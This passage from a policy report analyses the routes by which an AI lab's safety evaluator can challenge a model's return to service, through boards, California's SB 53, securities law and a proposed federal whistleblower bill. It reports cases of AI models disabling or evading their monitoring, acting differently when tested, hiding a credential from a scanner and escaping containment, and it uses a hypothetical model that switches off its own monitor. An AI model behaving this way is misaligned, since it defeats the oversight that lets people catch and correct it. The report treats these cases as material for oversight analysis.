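But the terms refer to the *release* of models, and the best-documented returns of 2026 were to internal use or training. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could reasonably claim a say over internal use, but management could dispute whether the power to halt extends that far. It is also unclear whether the committee has ever used the power. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

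More companies may soon have such a committee. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a committee. Anthropic's October filing for its listing describes a safety and risk committee of two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An overruled evaluator could naturally approach either of them because the Trust elected both, but the RSP gives their committee no role in deployment decisions.

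### November 2023: a board that listened and lost

The best-known case of insiders taking complaints to an AI company's board is the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. The complainants were senior, and one of them was himself a director. The board did what they seemed to want, but Altman was reinstated five days later.

Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had written a 52-page memo about Sam Altman while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. The memo, which independent directors had requested, accused Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. Much of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned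 of them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that two executives had told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and had provided screenshots and documents. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

One of the earlier episodes behind this distrust closely resembles version B. Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases. According to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the missed review. The directors learned of the test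 too late to prevent it, but the episode seems to have damaged their trust in what management told them.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public and the staff no examples. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. By 22 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and three of the directors who had voted against him, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

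The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, as the law firm WilmerHale accepted when it later reviewed the episode for a new board. But according to OpenAI's account of the review, the firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting him respond. Some of their evidence was second-hand. Sutskever testified that he had believed Murati's accounts of certain events without checking with the other people involved, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

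The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a poor test of whether a board can stop a model. WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not drive the decision, though Helen Toner's account gives safety processes a larger role. Keeping one model offline is also a far smaller act than dismissing a founder, and is unlikely to make 700 employees threaten to resign, as the dismissal did. But a long halt to an important product could hurt the same employees financially, and directors would need to explain it to them. In 2023 the board kept its evidence private, and almost everyone else had to guess at its reasons. An evaluator's objection should be easier to defend in public because it consists of test results that other researchers can examine.

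### The Aschenbrenner memo

The evaluator's position is closer to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ordinary member of staff at OpenAI who raised a risk with directors. He was a researcher on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

Leopold Aschenbrenner described his dismissal from OpenAI in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its models and research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. They raised the subject with management, which was angry that he had gone to the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged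 leak. He had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that it was dismissing him, rather than only warning him, because of the earlier memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. If she and Aschenbrenner meant the same incident, one of them has the order of events wrong.

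The stated and alleged reasons for the dismissal could both be true, since a company can have a genuine complaint about a leak and still judge it more harshly because of an old grievance. No court or outside investigator has published a finding on why he was dismissed. The warning is more useful to other employees. If it happened as he described, the memo reached the directors and led them to question management, and their questions exposed its author. Directors who follow up a technical complaint usually have to ask the people who run the system, who can often guess who made it. The evaluator would be just as easy to identify, because she had already made the same argument to the officer.

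### The evaluator's chances

At Anthropic, version B gives her better access to the board, because a director would receive her report, possibly before the model returns to service. A single director can't order a halt, but can call for a board meeting or phone the chief executive and ask him to wait. How much this helps her depends largely on which director receives the report.

In version A, she has no formal way to address Anthropic's directors before the model returns to service. She could write to Narasimhan or Liddell, who might read the message that evening, but she would be relying on their goodwill and on the company tolerating her going around the officer.

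At OpenAI, the directors' powers are clearer than whether her objection would reach them. If the Compliance team forwarded her concern the same day, the Safety and Security Committee could demand the test results and require more safeguards, though whether it could halt a return to purely internal use is debatable. If Compliance found nothing wrong with how the officer made the decision, the directors might never see her objection. She could write to Kolter directly, but Aschenbrenner's account would give her reason to hesitate.

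The content of a staff member's request may matter as much as who receives it. Directors have little time and probably can't judge whether a model recognises when it is being tested, so a request to overturn the officer's decision would force them to choose between two experts. A request for a one-week delay, to replay the original incidents and rerun the tests in edited form, is easier to grant. The directors would only have to accept that the tests are worth a week's delay, and the officer would have to explain why the model's return can't wait that long.

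## What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts how a company can react when an employee writes to a director or calls a company hotline. One part, chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code, sets duties for the developers of the most powerful models. Another, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protects some of their employees when they report dangers or breaches. An older provision that SB 53 leaves intact, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report violations of law. Together these laws could do a lot to protect the evaluator's job, but much less to keep the model out of service.

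### Who has protection

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026), the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably too short, because Anthropic had counted itself among the developers the bill would govern, in a letter of support quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

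Any employee of these companies may report a breach of law. Only a "covered employee" may also report a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which the Labor Code defines as any of four events:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), or their alteration or theft, that results in death, injury or property damage;
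2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The evaluator tests whether a model disables its monitoring, so she assesses the risk of the fourth event and is a covered employee on almost any reading. It is less clear whether her colleagues are covered. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the first event, which would bring in a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those of its members who work on catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*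 that staff need a way to report dangers whatever their role. One argument for the limit is that people who assess these risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports. But staff whose coverage is unclear can't know whether they are protected until a court decides, which happens after they have made the report.

Contractors fall outside both groups. Legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, in amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the amended bill as giving no protection to outside red-teamers and auditors. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing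 for employers in National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), suggested that developers make sure their contractors comply too, since California defines "employee" and joint employment broadly.

### What staff may report, and to whom

| | Report of a danger | Report of a breach of law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may make it | Covered employees | Any employee |
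| Subject | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk | A violation of state or federal law, including SB 53 |
| Recipients | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency; a public body conducting an investigation or hearing; a person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
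| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

The second column is useful because a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. Both topics bear directly on a return to service. However, the company decides what its framework requires and can loosen it at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

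Other reportable breaches include failing to notify the state of a critical safety incident and making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if the danger involves a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;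 or evading the control of its developer or user.

An employee can report a danger before anyone has died, since the figure of 50 describes how bad the incident could be. The Institute for Law & AI still considers the threshold unprecedented. Read literally, it excludes a foreseeable accident that would kill 49 people, even if the company were ignoring it, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either. The Institute also worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had nearly the opposite complaint. They wanted a clear standard and thought that "specific and substantial danger" left too much to interpretation in a field where experts disagree about what is risky. Both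 complaints have force because the number is exact, but employees can rarely estimate a model's potential harm that precisely.

The lists of recipients have some odd gaps. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a breach of law to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that receives companies' incident reports, but it doesn't protect her if she reports only a danger, not a breach of law. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". A single director may not count as a person with authority over the employee, especially a director of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Neither list includes private assessors such as Apollo Research, even when working inside the company.

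Neither list includes the press or the public, even when danger is imminent. The best argument for leaving them out is that the reports can contain dangerous information. The legislature found that releasing covered employees' reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and it exempted them from public records requests. But an employee who has tried every listed recipient without success must either give up or go public without the law's protection.

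### Good faith and reasonable cause

Both kinds of report require the employee to have reasonable cause to believe what she discloses. She can be wrong, as long as a reasonable person with the same facts would have believed the same thing. Luskin considers this standard worse than that of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law that she says requires only good faith. The Institute for Law & AI replies, in effect, that reasonable cause is already California's general standard and is fairly favourable to employees.

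SB 53 sets a lower standard for reporting internally than for protection against retaliation. Every large frontier developer must provide a reasonable process through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger or a breach of chapter 25.1, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. If she reports a sincere but poorly supported worry and the company identifies and punishes her, she may have no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as the law intended. There is a case for two standards, since companies should hear weak early warnings and a sincere belief alone may be too little to justify legal protection against dismissal. But an employee deciding whether to use the channel is unlikely to notice the difference.

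The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on anything it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. However, SB 53 doesn't forbid the company from telling the accused person about the report or letting them take part in the investigation.

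SB 53 does not forbid the company from looking for the author of an anonymous report. It also does not define the "reasonable" internal process it requires, so in-house lawyers whose duty is to the company could run the channel. The monthly update is slow for a dispute over a model's return to service, since a short pause could end before the first update was due.

### Remedies for retaliation

The burden of proof in court favours the employee. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This could decide a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which the company cites a leak and the employee cites an earlier memo, if the memo counted as a protected disclosure.

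An employee can also ask for an injunction before the trial. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules on retaliation, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. The injunction remains in force while the company appeals. The judge might use it to put her back in her job, but because the section concerns retaliation and gagging contracts, it gives her no way to ask a judge to keep the model offline.

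If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees. SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages, and Luskin expects this to cause further litigation. Luskin also notes that the law permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. The Institute and Greenberg Traurig both think employees can sue for damages, so the uncertainty is probably about how much they would receive and how long it would take.

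The state penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation under the older Labor Code rules. For most other breaches of SB 53, a large developer faces up to $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, which only just qualifies as large, these maximums are 0.002% and 0.2% of revenue. Business groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry, because existing law already protected staff who reported illegal conduct. This second objection largely holds for version B of the invented example, but much less for version A.

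### Versions A and B under the statute

In version B, omitting the risk assessment breaches SB 53 if the published framework requires it. The evaluator can report the breach without showing that anyone might die. She could go to her superiors, the Attorney General or, under section 1102.5, another state agency such as OES. The final law gives companies no grace period to correct violations, though business groups had asked for at least 60 days. Writing the assessment afterwards wouldn't erase the breach, but a court might set a lower penalty. She wouldn't have the same claim if the requirement appeared only in an internal manual.

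Version A is harder because the company followed its framework, so she has to rely on her right, as a covered employee, to report a danger. A model that switches off its own monitoring fits "evading the control of its frontier developer" fairly well. The size of the harm is harder to show, because the 4% and 0.5% rates in her tests measure how often the model disables monitoring, not what it would do afterwards. She would need to describe a specific route from an unmonitored model to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. For example, she could show that the model has access to the company's networks and can attack outside systems on its own. If the company's assessments rate the model as capable of catastrophic cyberattacks, they would support much of this argument.

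She also needs a reason to think the new test score is misleading. A hunch that the model recognises tests might support a good-faith internal report, but probably wouldn't amount to reasonable cause. Results showing that the model misbehaves more when she edits the tests to look like real work could amount to reasonable cause. She would be wise to run that comparison before going to the state, and to record when she ran it.

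In version A, she may be able to report a breach if the company makes misleading claims about the model. When a large developer releases a substantially modified model to outsiders, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If the company described the retrained model as eight times safer in either document and left out a known problem with the tests, she could report a misleading statement. The officer would answer that he had read her objection and honestly disagreed, which may well be enough for the good-faith exception.

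### Whether the original behaviour was a reportable incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the model's shutdown of its own monitoring counted as a critical safety incident and the company did not report it, any employee could report that failure as a breach, whether or not the later decision to bring the model back was sound.

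Only the fourth kind of incident could apply, because nobody was harmed. The model subverted monitoring outside a test, which meets two of the requirements for that kind. The other two are deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. A model that openly runs a command to stop its monitor may not have deceived anyone, but one that faked log entries to hide the shutdown would have. The OpenAI model that disguised an access credential from a security scanner falls in between, since it wrote openly about what it was doing. The company could also argue that a few minutes without monitoring, in an office where engineers noticed the problem, didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. So the original behaviour might qualify, but the company could conclude in good faith that it didn't.

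Luskin criticises the law for requiring dramatic harm, but she lists only the first three kinds of incident. The fourth, which is the most relevant to safety staff, requires no harm. However, it doesn't cover test results. The 0.5% of runs in which the retrained model still disables monitoring came from tests designed to elicit that behaviour, so they can't count as incidents.

In early October 2026, OpenAI reported a similar problem with agents it was using internally, which could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily find out whether a company has reported such a discovery to the state.

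The definition may not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nobody has publicly put the damage near $1 billion. It could count under the fourth kind only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself in the required way. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

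### What the two state offices can do with a report

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the OES online portal, where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The evaluator could use the portal herself, but if the company had already reported the incident on time, she might have no breach to disclose and therefore no clear protection.

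California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to do anything to a model. OES will receive the developer's quarterly summary of internal risks, but it doesn't approve the summary or the model's use.

The Attorney General has more power and runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees can use for either kind of report. The office must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the external channels for lacking any duty of confidentiality. That criticism seems too harsh on the hotline, since the Assembly committee's summary of existing law describes a duty to keep the identities of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review.

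Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. In version B, he could seek up to $1 million for the missing assessment, but the penalty wouldn't oblige the company to withdraw the model again. In version A, there may be no violation for him to pursue, and the Institute finds no clear mandate for him to intervene in such a case. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions and required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but SB 53 does neither.

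SB 53's supporters meant it to work differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the aim as generating evidence to inform later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined OES. The Attorney General's office is also building in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Until both offices have more specialists, they will find it hard to judge a technical dispute like the evaluator's in a few days.

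### Alleged breaches and the suit against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, made an early public allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model it was treating as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied any breach, arguing that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this one couldn't. The evaluator in version B could face a similar dispute over what the framework requires if the officer claimed that it didn't require an assessment for a retrained model.

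The largest case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices generally, so the state could perhaps also use it to raise a breach of SB 53.

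The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them. It also claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) was published. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it operates.

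Court orders under these older laws matter most here because, if the state won, they could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests models, which SB 53's penalties can't do directly. The Attorney General could therefore try to use these laws to block a model's return to service, and could in principle ask for an emergency order. He would have to learn of the return in time and persuade a judge that the danger was serious.

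The pace of this case isn't encouraging. Bonta sued about four months after the attack. His formal investigation was already open when he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena sought information but didn't order a halt, and OpenAI ended its autumn training pause within days of receiving it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages about selected incidents.

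An employee could supply some of the missing information to Bonta's office, which has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it through its website. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of any state law. An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's public assurances were misleading could therefore report a breach of the unfair competition law, even if OpenAI had followed its framework. This gives the evaluator in version A another possible route, one that doesn't depend on 50 casualties. It would be easiest to use if the company had made a specific public claim that her test results contradicted.

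More evidence about how these routes work should be available from 2027, unless Congress overrides the state law first. From 1 January, OES must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The Attorney General's report doesn't have to include breaches reported by other staff, and neither office has to record whether a model stayed in service after someone objected.

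## Federal, other state and European authorities

An employee who objects to a model's return to service can approach a federal agency, another state, the European Commission or a member of Congress, as well as California's officials. For each, she needs to know whether she may lawfully disclose her concerns to them, whether the law protects her job if she does, and whether they can stop or delay the model's return.

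In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees and contractors immunity under trade secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In version B of the invented example, where the officer skipped a required risk assessment, the evaluator could describe the retrained model's test results to an official. In version A the officer broke no rule, so the evaluator may not have this immunity. Without it, she would have to leave out confidential details or rely on a law that covers reports of danger. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials.

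The answers to the other two questions vary much more:

| Authority | Reports that carry protection | Power over a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Suspected securities violations, such as misleading statements to investors | None |
| Commerce Department | Those that SB 53 or another whistleblower law covers | Export controls |
| New York agencies | Breaches of law and dangers to public health or safety, for staff in the state | Penalties under the RAISE Act from 2027 |
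| Illinois agencies | Much the same, for staff in the state | None under the state's whistleblower law |
| European Commission's AI Office | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, mainly for people working in the EU | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |
| UK authorities | Breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, for workers in Britain | None specific to AI |
| Members of Congress | Depends on the subject and on where the employee works | None without a new law |

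### Securities law after Anthropic's listing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, this can include staff of companies with AI products if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the fraud occurred, and may report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor.

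A misleading statement about safety can amount to securities fraud. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule bars companies from making untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. After a fatal 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing gave assurances that the aircraft was safe. The SEC found that Boeing already knew of a safety problem with the flight-control software, and in 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the finding. The SEC has also settled charges against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

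If the company in version A told investors that its retrained model was eight times safer but left out the evidence that the model recognises tests, the evaluator could report the statement as potentially misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a share prospectus can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis, so the officer might not be able to defend the statement as his honest opinion. The evaluator would have a weaker case if the company had said nothing to investors about the model, which is likely when a model returns only to internal use.

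Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. The listing brings Anthropic's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, which mainly adds protection when they report suspected investor fraud to a supervisor or to Congress without going to the SEC. They already had some protection under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also covers employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Anthropic's staff also have more to report on now, since a listed company makes regular statements to investors. OpenAI does not appear to have listed its shares by early December, so its staff would generally still have to report to the SEC to get protection under federal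 securities law.

Outside evaluators might also benefit from the listing. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares the contractors in that case with staff of independent organisations that test AI models. But many of these organisations work with developers in unpaid partnerships and may not count as contractors.

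Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can win back her job and lost pay. Under Dodd-Frank, she can go straight to court and win double her lost pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

The SEC can fine a company and seek court orders against further misleading statements, but these powers don't give it control over a model. The company could comply by correcting what it told investors while keeping the model running. In the Boeing case, the aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in 2019, and the SEC settlement came more than three years later.

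### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

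In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements. Their letter alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also objected to non-disparagement terms with no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to obtain all the agreements, make OpenAI tell current and former staff about their rights, and fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

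The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty in response to the complaint. This doesn't show that the complaint was unfounded, since the SEC investigates confidentially and often closes matters without telling the public. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns three months after the complaint, which probably contributed to that decision, although the press and Congress were also putting pressure on the company at the time.

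### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Securities law helps only when an employee can present a danger as a fraud on investors. The main proposal to remove that difficulty is S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would protect staff anywhere in the country who report one of three things:

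- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The third category has no casualty threshold, so the evaluator wouldn't have to predict harm on the scale that SB 53 requires. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in protection for people who report dangers that break no law. The bill also covers contractors and former staff. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

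An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back with her previous seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She could take the case to a federal jury if the Labor Department hadn't decided it within 180 days, and her employer couldn't force her into arbitration first. The bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, but she must first complain to the Labor Department under procedures borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day deadline.

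Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The evaluator in version A would face this defence because her company retrained the model, tested it again and read her objection.

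The problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that conduct falls within one of its categories, even if she is mistaken. But she would still need a reasonable basis for calling the company's response inadequate, such as worse results on tests edited to look like real work.

Many of their other proposals address ways in which a company can put pressure on staff without dismissing them unlawfully under the bill as written:

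- **Outside evaluators.** The bill covers a developer's own employees and contractors, but perhaps not someone employed by a separate testing organisation. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- **Equity.** They cite self-reported figures that put median yearly pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about compensation for shares that an employee hasn't fully earned yet, so double back pay might leave out much of what she lost.
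- **Visas.** A dismissed employee who depends on her employer for a visa can lose her right to stay in the country. They want immigration authorities to let her stay and work while her complaint is pending.
- **Timing.** Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- **State law.** The bill protects reports of federal violations only. They would add violations of state AI laws such as SB 53, and reports to state officials.
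- **Going public.** They would protect a public disclosure if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. CoinGape puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, and 1% of that would be $810 million. The corresponding penalty in California's Labor Code is $10,000. They also want courts to be able to protect an employee's job during the case. The aviation procedures that the bill borrows already let the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement, but only after it has investigated and found reasonable cause.

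Public objections to S. 1792 are harder to find than endorsements. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports a letter of support from 22 groups. California business groups have complained that such a standard is too vague, and their complaint would apply with more force to a federal bill that doesn't define the size of the danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) replies that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades. This answers the objection to the wording well, but judges have mostly applied the standard to government work and would have little precedent for a disputed AI test.

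Some AI staff may already have similar protection. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects federal contractors' employees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the official who oversees the contract. An evaluator whose company sells models to the government might therefore have federal protection even in version A, although a court could require the danger to be connected to the contract. A separate bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, would extend the parallel rule for defence contractors from employees to a wider class of "protected individuals".

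### The attempts to pass it

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the bill's last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, since Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass.

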